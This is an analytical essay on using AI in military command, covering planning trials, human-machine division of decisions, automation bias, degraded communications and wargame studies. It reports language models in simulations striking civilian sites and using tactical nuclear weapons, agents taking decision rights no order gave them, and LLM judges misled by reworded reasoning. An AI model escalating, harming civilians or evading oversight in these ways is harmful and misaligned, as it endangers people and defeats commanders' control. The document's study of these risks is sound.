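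Grading more plans from each tool reduces the effect. With 300 independent plans per tool, the best score would average about 83 per cent. But plans for the same problem are not independent, as the tool with one large flaw at DASH 2 shows. For example, 300 plans for a single drifting ship test a tool in only one situation.

Economists call this bias the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces it from research on auctions for oil leases to rankings of language models. In an auction, the company that bids most for a lease is often the one that most overestimated the oil. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a worse case in a popular ranking of chatbots, where developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points on the ranking's scale. The Air Force was more open, since Ohlund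 said his figure was for the best tool.

Luck cannot explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent. If all six tools had a true validity of 48 per cent and judges scored 30 independent plans from each, the best tool would average only about 60 per cent. Even if all six had a true validity of 80 per cent, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that the best would produce at least 29 valid plans out of 30. The winning tool was probably good at these problems, but 97 per cent probably overestimates how well it would do on the next set. Nobody outside the Air Force can calculate by how much without knowing the number of problems and plans.

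Organisers have good reason to identify the best of the six tools, because an air force would buy only that one. That does not make its score a good forecast of how it would perform later, and the usual remedy is to test it again on problems that played no part in choosing it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for a measure of uncertainty with any human baseline, and for an explanation if the human and model results use different kinds of statistic. Both would suit DASH as well. Its human average of 48 per cent could mean that every crew was mediocre, or that a few experienced crews did very well and the rest badly. In the second case, better training or staffing might achieve part of the improvement expected from the software.

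### What a fairer trial would measure

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the tools should become components of a larger command system, and he does not present them as replacements for planners. He told SIGNAL Media that the team had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action. The sprints are also meant to help the Air Force write requirements and find out what companies can build quickly. A two-week event suits those purposes, but a trial meant to establish whether the third premise is true would need a different design.

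The Army ran something closer to it decades ago with its CADET planning program. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers compared plans for five scenarios that staffs had written by hand with CADET plans that a retired officer had lightly edited. They disguised half of each kind to look like the other, adding spelling mistakes to some of CADET's plans. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, then graded randomly assigned plans without knowing which were CADET's.

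CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including editing, just over a hundredth of the labor the manual process required. Each judge reviewed only four plans and the grades varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of a full point in quality. But blind grading removed an obvious source of bias, and counting the editing time measured speed much more accurately than timing the program alone would have.

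A follow-up to DASH could use the same method with a few additions:

- Crews would work with and without the software in random order, on familiar and unfamiliar problems, and some crews would include space, cyber and naval specialists.
- Everyone would get the same cleaned-up data in searchable form, and the clock would include the time spent preparing it.
- The organisers would publish scores for every tool and crew, then retest the best tool on new problems.
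- Judges would record how serious each error was, since a plan that wastes fuel and one that loses a tanker are both invalid.
- The clock would stop when somebody had checked a plan and was willing to use it.
- An opposing team would try to defeat the valid plans, to find out which were good.

The trial would also need about 140 separate problems to measure a validity of around 90 per cent to within five points either way. DASH 2 covered roughly 20 in an hour, so testing one tool at that pace would take about seven hours of simulation. Human crews would take longer, but they could divide the problems between them.

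Much of the equipment for this already exists, because the research laboratory has software that records runs with and without the tools. But Ohlund said after the July 2026 trial that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which require battle managers to weigh one risk against another. These problems are more realistic, but judges will disagree more often about which plans are valid, and a score like 97 per cent will be harder to interpret.

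## Dividing decisions between commanders and machines

The fourth premise in the case for AI is that commanders decide better with AI than without it. DASH 3 does not settle this, because the Air Force published scores for people and for software but not for crews using the software. The answer depends partly on how a headquarters divides the work between people and software, which can do anything from displaying a map to firing a missile.

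### Four arrangements and four functions

An officer and a machine can share a decision in four ways:

- The machine informs. It presents facts, and the officer works out what to do.
- The machine recommends. It proposes an action, and nothing happens until the officer approves.
- The machine acts unless vetoed. It announces an action and goes ahead after a set time unless the officer stops it.
- The machine acts alone. The officer may find out afterwards.

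Military writers often use "human in the loop" when the machine only recommends actions, and "human on the loop" when it acts unless an officer vetoes. The difference matters most when the officer is busy. If a machine produces 40 proposals an hour and the officer has time to read only 10, a human-in-the-loop system leaves the other 30 waiting, and some will be out of date before anyone reads them. A human-on-the-loop system would carry out those 30 without anyone having read them.

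One label rarely fits a whole system, because a decision involves several kinds of work. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided decision-making into four functions, which Richard and colleagues also cite: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can choose a different arrangement for each function, as in these two invented systems.

| Function | Strike-planning tool | Ship's missile defence |
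|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Acts alone: sends a drone to look again at a suspicious vehicle | Acts alone: points the radar at a new object |
| Analysing it | Acts unless vetoed: labels the vehicle a missile launcher unless an analyst objects within five minutes | Acts alone: classifies the object as an incoming missile |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends: proposes an aircraft and a weapon | Acts unless vetoed: picks an interceptor |
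| Carrying it out | Informs: shows the route to a pilot, who flies the mission | Acts alone: fires when the veto period ends |

An officer approves every strike planned with the tool, but only after the software has chosen where to look and labelled what it found. If the label is wrong, careful thought about which weapon to use will not correct it.

### Decision rights that nobody assigned

When an agent chooses its own sources, it gains a share of decision rights that can be enough to determine what the commander believes. Suppose a commander asks whether a bridge is clear of enemy air defences. The agent can query a satellite archive, a drone and the reports of a ground patrol. It finds a satellite picture from that morning that shows no air defences and reports that the bridge is clear. The patrol saw a launcher under some trees at noon, but the agent never requested its report. The commander's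 formal authority has not changed, but the agent decided how much evidence was enough without any order giving it that right.

Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem at sea, where an agent maintains the picture for a group of ships. The agent both identifies gaps in that picture and queries the ships and aircraft it expects to fill them. An officer coming on watch therefore inherits a display that mixes what sensors observed with what the agent inferred from earlier observations.

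Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, concludes that militaries cannot justify any use of agents built on language models to combine sensor data or manage a battle where people may die. Such an agent can task another sensor or stop looking on its own initiative. It also interprets the sensor data. If radar shows something moving at 45 miles per hour and a camera tracks something at 38, the agent may classify both as the same vehicle. If there were really two vehicles, one would be missing from the picture before any person looked at it. Davidovic thinks that human judgement later in the process cannot make up for this, but rejects a ban as unrealistic.

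This conclusion seems too strong. Commanders have never read all the raw intelligence, and human analysts also leave things out, but a commander can question those analysts and hold them responsible. Designers could recover some of this control by listing the sources an agent must check before it reports on a target, and having it display any it skipped. In the bridge example, a rule requiring the agent to read patrol reports would have prevented the mistake. Such a rule covers only omissions that somebody foresaw, and it does not help with Davidovic's two vehicles, because the agent consulted both sensors but combined their data wrongly. An analyst would need to see the two original tracks to notice the error.

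### Do people with AI outperform people or AI alone?

The broadest evidence on the fourth premise comes from outside the armed forces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

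The results of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat the people by 0.46, but where the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Combinations also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss from combining the two disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was going away.

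The same pattern appeared in a larger analysis limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 70 per cent of people working alone, but only about 36 per cent of performances by the better of the two.

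An example shows how both results can occur together. An officer working alone picks the right option in 70 cases out of 100, and a program picks it in 90. The officer then reviews the program's choices and overrides 15 of them. Five of these overrides correct a mistake, and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one. Together they get 85 right, which is much better than the officer's 70 but worse than the program's 90. Review raises the program's score only if the officer corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

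The fourth premise compares commanders with and without AI, so the gain over people alone supports it. The loss against AI alone matters when choosing how to divide decisions, because requiring an officer to approve everything may lower accuracy when the software is already better. The officer may still be worth keeping, because these scores treat all mistakes as equally bad, and one of the five mistakes the officer corrected might have been a strike on a hospital. If that mistake does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, the program alone does as much harm as 29 ordinary mistakes, and the pair does as much as 15.

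The averages are also a weak guide to any particular headquarters. About 93 per cent of the variation in the 2026 results came from real differences between experiments, such as their tasks and participants, rather than from chance. The researchers found studies partly through earlier reviews of fields like medicine, education and software engineering. Unlike a doctor, who usually learns eventually whether a diagnosis was right, a commander may never find out what the rejected plan would have achieved.

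### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also trust a machine too little, like the officer who overrode ten correct answers. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.

Richard and colleagues review decades of research on people who supervise automated systems. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people then follow the situation less closely and recover worse when the automation fails. They also pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, which leaves them least prepared for rare failures. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles and several machines at once, the time available is one of the best predictors of whether they can take over successfully,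 and often matters more than experience. Generals choosing between plans may behave differently from people supervising vehicles, but their rank is unlikely to compensate for having only 30 seconds to decide.

This makes a high approval rate hard to interpret. Officers may approve nearly everything because the recommendations are good, or because approval has become a habit. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject recommendations and why. A headquarters could also plant recommendations it knows to be bad in an exercise. If officers approve 98 per cent of the ordinary recommendations and 12 of 20 planted bad ones, their approval is a weak safeguard.

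Explanations are the usual remedy, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its output, but the comparison was exploratory, so other features of the experiments may account for the difference. Richard and colleagues review some work in which explanations increased over-reliance, especially when they were hard to follow or only made the output sound more plausible.

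Both findings can be true. Suppose explanations make the officer in the earlier example more willing to accept the program's choices, right or wrong, so that they override 4 instead of 15. Two of these overrides correct a mistake and two introduce one. The pair now gets 90 choices right instead of 85, and an experimenter would report that explanations helped. But the officer catches only two of the program's ten mistakes, down from five.

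Explanations are most useful for checking a plan when they state facts that someone can verify. For example, a battle manager who reads that a weapon needs a clear view of the target, and that the weather report is six hours old, knows to check the current weather. A fluent paragraph about how the plan serves the commander's intent would mostly encourage them to agree with it.

### Checking 300 options

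Even a sceptical officer may not have time to check a program's recommendations. At DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced about 300 options per problem, and 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid. These figures may describe different programs, but if 70 per cent of 300 options were valid, an officer would have to find the 90 that were not. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take five hours, and an error such as ignoring the clouds over a target would probably take longer than a minute to find.

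Software can do some of the checking. Suppose an automatic filter applies rules about fuel, range and weather to all 300 options, and removes 60 of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. This is about what the single adjustment at DASH 2 would have achieved. The remaining 240 options still include 30 bad ones, and reading all 240 takes four hours. The filter misses any fault that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a plan that destroys a bridge the commander needs next week. It will also pass an impossible plan if an empty tanker is recorded as full.

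Ranking saves far more time, because the officer can read just the top five of the 240 plans. If the ranking is unrelated to the remaining faults, there is about a 51 per cent chance that all five are valid and almost no chance that all five are bad. The officer never sees the other 235, which may include the best plan. A scoring error can also push bad plans to the top, as it can in a simulator.

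An officer who samples 30 of the 240 options at random and finds four bad ones can estimate that between 5 and 30 per cent of the batch is bad. That may be enough to decide whether to use the program tonight, but it does not show which of the unread options are bad. Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. If three of the 240 options would break the law, the sample has a 67 per cent chance of missing all three.

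Another language model could act as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge performed well on every type of task in the first benchmark to compare such judges with experts' assessments of what agents did. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning could change the verdict. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy able to influence that text could exploit this weakness. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to sorting outputs than to certifying them.

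Asking for fewer options may be the simplest solution. If three options each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 97 per cent, and reading all three takes three minutes. Options from the same program often share a fault, so getting them from different programs would be better. A large search can still be worthwhile for finding an unusually good plan.

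The fourth premise is therefore plausible for tasks where software performs well and officers have time to check the errors that matter. Research on other kinds of work supports it on average, but it remains unproven for command.

### Escalation and attacks on civilians in simulated wars

Some errors are too serious to accept even at a low rate. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models would attack civilians in a simulated war. Each model went through 30 simulations of 14 turns, playing all six fictional countries in a crisis that began when one launched a surprise attack on another. Each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee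 camps.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The models attacked civilian sites more often as the war continued. At least one country struck a civilian site in 2.5 per cent of the first four turns, but in 25.3 per cent of the last five.

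In each simulation, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. A program that chose at random would hit civilian sites about 42 times, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But the law of war forbids even rare deliberate attacks on civilian sites, and every model often struck dual-use sites, which may or may not be lawful.

*WARBENCH* tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Some scenarios included human shields or military targets next to protected buildings. The leading closed models generally stayed within the law, but violation rates for small models designed to run on field computers approached 70 per cent. Compressing models to fit limited hardware also made their decisions much worse, while having them reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. These differences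 matter for dispersed units, which may have to use whatever model their own equipment can run.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied nuclear escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

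Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every one it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. Command constantly involves deadlines, but a buyer who tested the model only without them would have considered it cautious.

The 95 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players. If each side had only a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each move, regardless of earlier moves, about 95 per cent of games that long would include at least one use. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) also changes what the figure measures, applying it to threats, which are much less serious than use.

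Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. That is a fair criticism of the count of all-out wars, but it does not explain the models' own decisions to use tactical weapons.

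*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models separate questions instead of running a continuous game. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added pressure to some of the questions. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

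Their answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Staff who ask only once could therefore receive a confident recommendation when asking again would have produced a very different one. Repeating the question would often expose this, but it would also give staff more to read. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, because the most consistent model on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

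### Unrealistic prompts and superseded models

These simulations differ from a headquarters in ways that probably affected the results. Half the actions in Drinkall's list were strikes, and the instructions to the countries omitted the law of war. A military version would presumably have a narrower set of options and explicit legal rules. The model chose by itself in all these tests, while most military proposals have it recommend an action to an officer.

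Multiple-choice questions restrict a model further, because it cannot ask for more information or attach a condition. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions, and models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers on escalation. But when models proposed alternatives, across all topics, at least one of two reviewers could match 70 per cent of them to the answer the model had usually given before. The format distorted the results somewhat but does not seem to have caused them.

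Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models show how the models behave but very little about how people would handle a crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, because much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make deterrence work. Models learn from these texts and not from the private discussions in which officials express doubts. This is a good explanation, but the behaviour is just as worrying in a planning tool built on the same model.

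Testing whether the models are worse than people would be more useful, but neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same task. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but one game is not enough to settle the question.

All these models are also out of date. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 were already old when Drinkall published, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the 2026 studies. Current models may be more or less restrained, so their exact percentages would probably differ. However, armed forces do not always run the latest model, because certification is slow. In the same simulated war, LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in four times as many runs as Gemini-2.5, so a force's choice of model affects how much legal risk it accepts.

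### Which judgements people should keep

The research on teams suggests giving people and software separate parts of a task, instead of having people approve everything the software does. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the labour, although they cannot show that the division caused the improvement. Software might work out routes, fuel and timing, leaving officers to spend their time on questions they are better placed to answer, such as which targets to choose and how large a reserve to keep.

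A commander has to set limits on software according to the consequences of an action, such as requiring approval for any change that leaves a force unprotected. Limits based on the type of action, such as letting software move units but not fire weapons, can miss dangerous changes. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to reassign the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are routine changes of assignment in the database, but the second could lose the battle.

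People also need to keep the decisions that someone must be accountable for, even if software makes fewer mistakes. These include whether something is a lawful target, how much harm to civilians a military gain can justify, and whether to take a step that could widen the war. Davidovic notes that the main international discussions on military AI call for human judgement over weapons. An officer cannot exercise that judgement by approving a target from a one-line summary, so the software has to show the evidence for and against its recommendation.

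The commander should also decide any change of purpose. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may reorder a force's priorities because it has new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent, and that the resulting orders can look identical in either case. The agent should at least report the change and the information that prompted it.

For the fastest decisions, people can make judgements in advance. The captain of a ship under missile attack has no time to consider each interceptor, but can decide earlier that day when the ship's defence system may fire by itself, and withdraw permission when airliners are nearby. This works better for missile defence than for choosing targets ashore, because an incoming missile is much easier to describe in advance than a lawful target in a town.

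Each decision reserved for people takes some of their time. If an officer can read about ten proposals an hour and is given eleven, the officer will sign one without thinking about it.

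## Command when links are cut and information is false

The fifth premise in the case for AI, that the gain survives lost links and deception, faces an objection that applies especially to A2/AD:

1. AI planning needs current data, and connections to bring the data in and send orders out.
2. An opponent trying to keep a force out of a region will attack both.
3. The software will then give worse advice, or none.
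4. So AI helps least in the kind of war that armed forces are buying it for.

The third step is also true of people. A staff with telephones and paper maps plans badly when reports stop arriving, so the objection succeeds only if AI stops being an improvement on that staff. Suppose judges mark plans out of 100, with these invented results:

| | Links working | Links down | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
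| Staff alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff with tool A | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Staff with tool B | 80 | 35 | 45 |

When the links fail, the staff's score falls further with Tool A than without it, but the tool still adds 10 points. With Tool B, the staff do worse than if they had never had it, perhaps because they stopped keeping a paper map. A large drop in an AI system's performance therefore does not refute the premise unless we also know how far people's performance would have dropped without the system.

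### How much the software depends on its links

Some software depends on network links more than other software does. An optimiser that assigns four aircraft to three bases can run on a laptop, using fuel data the squadron already has. The largest language models run in the cloud, meaning distant data centres that users reach over a network. Colonel Jason Quinter, who then led Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps' contribution to CJADC2, said in 2024 that the joint effort would not come to fruition without the cloud, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026).

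Defense One notes that US operations over the past two decades mostly took place in the Middle East, against opponents who could not disrupt critical communications, and that Ukraine's experience suggests a capable enemy would attack the cloud early. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises US forces to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Connecting systems can also concentrate the risk. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype puts more than 40 applications behind one interface. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) says this could make it one of the military's most attractive hacking targets.

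Degraded communications, meaning links that are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited in capacity, can sometimes still carry data. On a link that carries only 1,000 bits a second, a 5-megabyte photograph would take about 11 hours to send, while a 200-byte message giving a vehicle's type, position and time would take less than two seconds. Software beside the camera that turns the photograph into the message is more useful on this link than on a fast one, but headquarters cannot look at the photograph to check that the software identified the vehicle correctly.

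### Where a ship may be after six hours

Suppose a satellite detects an enemy ship, which then sails at 20 knots (20 nautical miles an hour) on an unknown course. After 30 minutes, the ship may be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of the sighting, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After six hours, it may be anywhere within 120 nautical miles, an area of about 45,200 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so it becomes 144 times as large when the sighting is 12 times as old.

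A patrol aircraft that searches 5,000 square nautical miles an hour could cover the small circle in under four minutes. The large one would take nine hours, and the ship could be far outside it by then. The circle's area grows at 2π*v*²*t*, where *v* is the ship's speed and *t* is the hours since the sighting. Two hours after the sighting, it is growing as fast as the aircraft can search.

Neither a person nor a program can recover the missing information by thinking faster. With a fast planner, the circle grows less before anyone acts, but this helps mainly when the sighting is fresh. The table compares one minute of planning with 19 minutes, roughly what people took at DASH 3.

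| Age of sighting when planning starts | Area after 19 minutes | Area after 1 minute | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 838 sq nm | 335 sq nm | 60% |
| 6 hours | 50,140 sq nm | 45,490 sq nm | 9% |

So much of the benefit of quick planning disappears when reports arrive late, even if the software itself works perfectly.

The circle is a worst case, because coasts block some courses and an escort has to stay near the ships it protects. A program trained on earlier voyages may narrow the search considerably, as long as the ship's captain does nothing unusual.

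A planner can at least know when a reported position is too old to use. If a plan tolerates an error of 10 nautical miles, this sighting is good for half an hour. In a fictional battle that Niewood and colleagues describe, the network sends out a missile launcher's coordinates with an estimate of how long they will remain valid. This seems a simple safeguard, but Corbett complains that Army command systems display uncertainty poorly, which suggests that it is not yet standard. Without such a label, a program may treat a six-hour-old position as current, whereas an officer might remember when the report came in.

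### Missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* measured how missing and conflicting information affects language models' decisions. Its decision score, from 0 to 1, covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with the full scenarios, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences removed, 0.74 with 40 per cent removed and 0.52 with 60 per cent removed. Contradictions lowered the score more than omissions did, to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the tactical data.

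Some of this fall was unavoidable, because no planner can allow for a hospital beside the target if the sentence mentioning it is missing. *WARBENCH* did not give officers the same incomplete scenarios, so its results cannot distinguish tool A from tool B.

How the models failed is more worrying than their scores. When the details of terrain and civilians disappeared but troop numbers remained, they often decided by comparing those numbers alone. When two reports disagreed, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. They did not reliably become cautious or ask for clarification. Newer models may do better, and a real planning system could let the model request another look at the target, which the test did not allow.

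Designers can also keep the model from hiding contradictions. Separate software could check whether two reports disagree and make the planning tool produce a plan for each version. If one report puts an enemy battalion north of a river and another puts it south, the officer could then look for a plan that works tolerably in both cases, or decide to wait and send a drone. The officer would have more plans to read, however, and the number doubles with each independent contradiction, so five contradictions would give 32 versions of the battlefield.

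### Deception and corrupted data

False information is harder to handle than missing information because nothing on the display looks wrong. A commander may send someone to check a road if there is no information about it, but probably won't if the screen shows it as clear. In Niewood and colleagues' fictional war, the enemy uses convincing decoys and gets false data into the shared picture.

Reports that agree offer less protection against false information than they seem to, because some may be copies of others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a missile launcher is in a certain wood, and each source is right 80 per cent of the time. If three independent sources all place it there, the probability rises to 98 per cent (0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability is only 80 per cent. Connected headquarters routinely copy reports,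 so software that combines them must record where each one originated. It should also give more weight to agreement between different kinds of sensor, since the same deception may not work on both.

People can be deceived too, but shared software can cause every headquarters to be deceived at once. If ten headquarters each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a decoy, the chance that all ten would be wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same program and the same data, it is 20 per cent. The true difference is smaller because human staffs read the same reports and went to the same schools, so their errors are not independent either. The difference still matters because an army can recover more easily from one deceived headquarters than from ten.

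A unit under electronic attack may not realise it. At the Army's Ivy Mass exercise in 2026, soldiers whose communications were only partly degraded tended to assume that their equipment was faulty and spent their time on repairs, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*. The Army is developing algorithms to distinguish jamming from equipment faults. If they work, this use of AI would become more valuable as links get worse.

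### Smaller models and local copies of data

Edge AI is one answer to a lost connection. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes it as running AI on local hardware, close to where the data originate. A forward unit's laptop cannot run the largest models, so it matters how much worse a smaller one performs.

The most favourable evidence comes from a developer. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, trained a model with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with OpenAI's cloud-based GPT-5 on four military question-and-answer tests, at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but on a short test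 that is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On the 142-question cyber test, the small model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, and the difference was still not statistically significant.

*WARBENCH* found the opposite with three models of roughly three to four billion parameters on a gaming laptop. Their decisions scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and between 0.10 and 0.15 when the models were compressed to four bits per parameter. They took 17 to 31 seconds to answer, over the benchmark's five-second limit. That delay would rule them out for missile defence, but a battalion planning the next day's move could wait that long.

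The two results are compatible. EdgeRunner's model is several times larger and had military training. Its tests mostly covered information that was already written down, such as medical procedures, while *WARBENCH* tested decisions in particular battles. Compression alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because FitzGerald and colleagues also stored much of their model in a four-bit format. A company commander could reasonably use such a model to look up a procedure, but its test scores give little reason to let it choose a target.

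*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a common safeguard for local models, restricting their answers to verified documents. MATE, the program in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), similarly retrieves material from a reference manual. This should reduce invented answers, but a manual doesn't contain current information such as the enemy's position.

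A unit cut off from headquarters needs its own copy of operational data and some way to update it. Project Dynamis plans to evaluate software from the company Ditto that lets radios, phones and drones exchange data directly, without a central server. If a drone's operator and a nearby mortar crew both lose contact with headquarters, they can still share what the drone sees. But data from elsewhere start to go out of date as soon as the outside link drops, and every extra copy is another that the enemy could capture.

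### Orders for when nobody answers

Other solutions don't need a computer when the link fails. Niewood and colleagues propose that commanders delegate authority in advance, under specified conditions. For example, an order might allow a ship's captain who has been out of contact for two hours to take over any friendly drones within radio range.

Once the link is gone, the commander cannot withdraw that permission. Two captains may be within range of the same drone, and one may need it far more. The permission also takes effect whenever contact fails, so an enemy can influence when it begins by interrupting the link.

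A plan can also have branches, which state beforehand what a unit will do if a bridge falls or a tanker fails to arrive. AI could help here because it can draft the branches while the links are still up. If each of four events can turn out in three ways, there are 81 combinations. A staff might write orders for the few most likely combinations, while software could draft orders for all 81 and group those that call for the same action. Soldiers could still rehearse only a few of them, and none would cover an event that nobody had listed.

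Under mission command, subordinates can respond to events their orders did not anticipate because they know the purpose of the operation. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) gives seven principles on which this approach depends, including competent subordinates, mutual trust and a willingness to accept risk. These take years to develop, so an armed force cannot wait until its satellites fail to start preparing.

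### Does a better picture pull decisions upwards?

Central command is better at allocating scarce equipment. If two strikes need the same jamming aircraft, for example, separate units might each assume that it is theirs. Distributed command is better able to continue when the link fails, because the central plan does not reflect anything that happened after its last update, while the people on the spot can see what has changed.

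Shared AI tools could alter this balance even when the network is working properly. McGiffin argues that US forces delegated authority because senior commanders were too far from events to decide in time. A network that gives a general a nearly immediate picture of events, with analysis, weakens that reason, and he thinks it makes some intermediate headquarters unnecessary. He concludes that US forces will have to change their doctrine to get the full benefit of such a network.

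His argument assumes the network survives. He cites anti-access weapons as a reason to build the network, but an opponent who has them will also try to break it. If the network failed, an army that had removed its intermediate headquarters would lack the people best placed to take over.

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose using AI to support delegation. Software would condense the detail going up to headquarters and send down only the short guidance each unit needs. The design is sensible and suits low-bandwidth links. However, they admit that the visibility it gives senior leaders can tempt them to supervise every tactical decision.

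Generals may be tempted to direct distant platoons themselves, because AI removes much of the effort this used to take. A general who can see a platoon on a screen, with a recommended move beside it, only has to approve the move. The intervention may be right, since headquarters might know about a minefield that the lieutenant does not. The harm comes later, if the link is cut and the lieutenant, after a year of waiting for instructions, is not used to deciding alone.

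No public trial has measured whether this happens. Exercise organisers could find out quite easily by counting how often higher headquarters changes a small unit's decisions with and without the shared tools. A commander could restrict such interventions to stated reasons, such as a danger the unit cannot see, but that would slow some useful corrections as well as unnecessary ones.

### When separated units see different battles

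Suppose a reconnaissance unit sees enemy tanks turn towards a bridge at noon. It has lost contact with everyone else, and its software recommends destroying the bridge. An infantry battalion to the south has only that morning's data, which shows the tanks far away, and its software recommends crossing the same bridge to attack. Each plan is sound given its unit's data, but together they could strand the battalion on the far side of the river.

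Identical data can also cause trouble. Suppose two flights of aircraft both have an old record of one free parking space at Alder, the imaginary base in the diversion example. If each flight uses its own copy of the same program, both copies may send an aircraft to that space. A language model might also give the two flights different advice from the same data, because its answers vary between runs.

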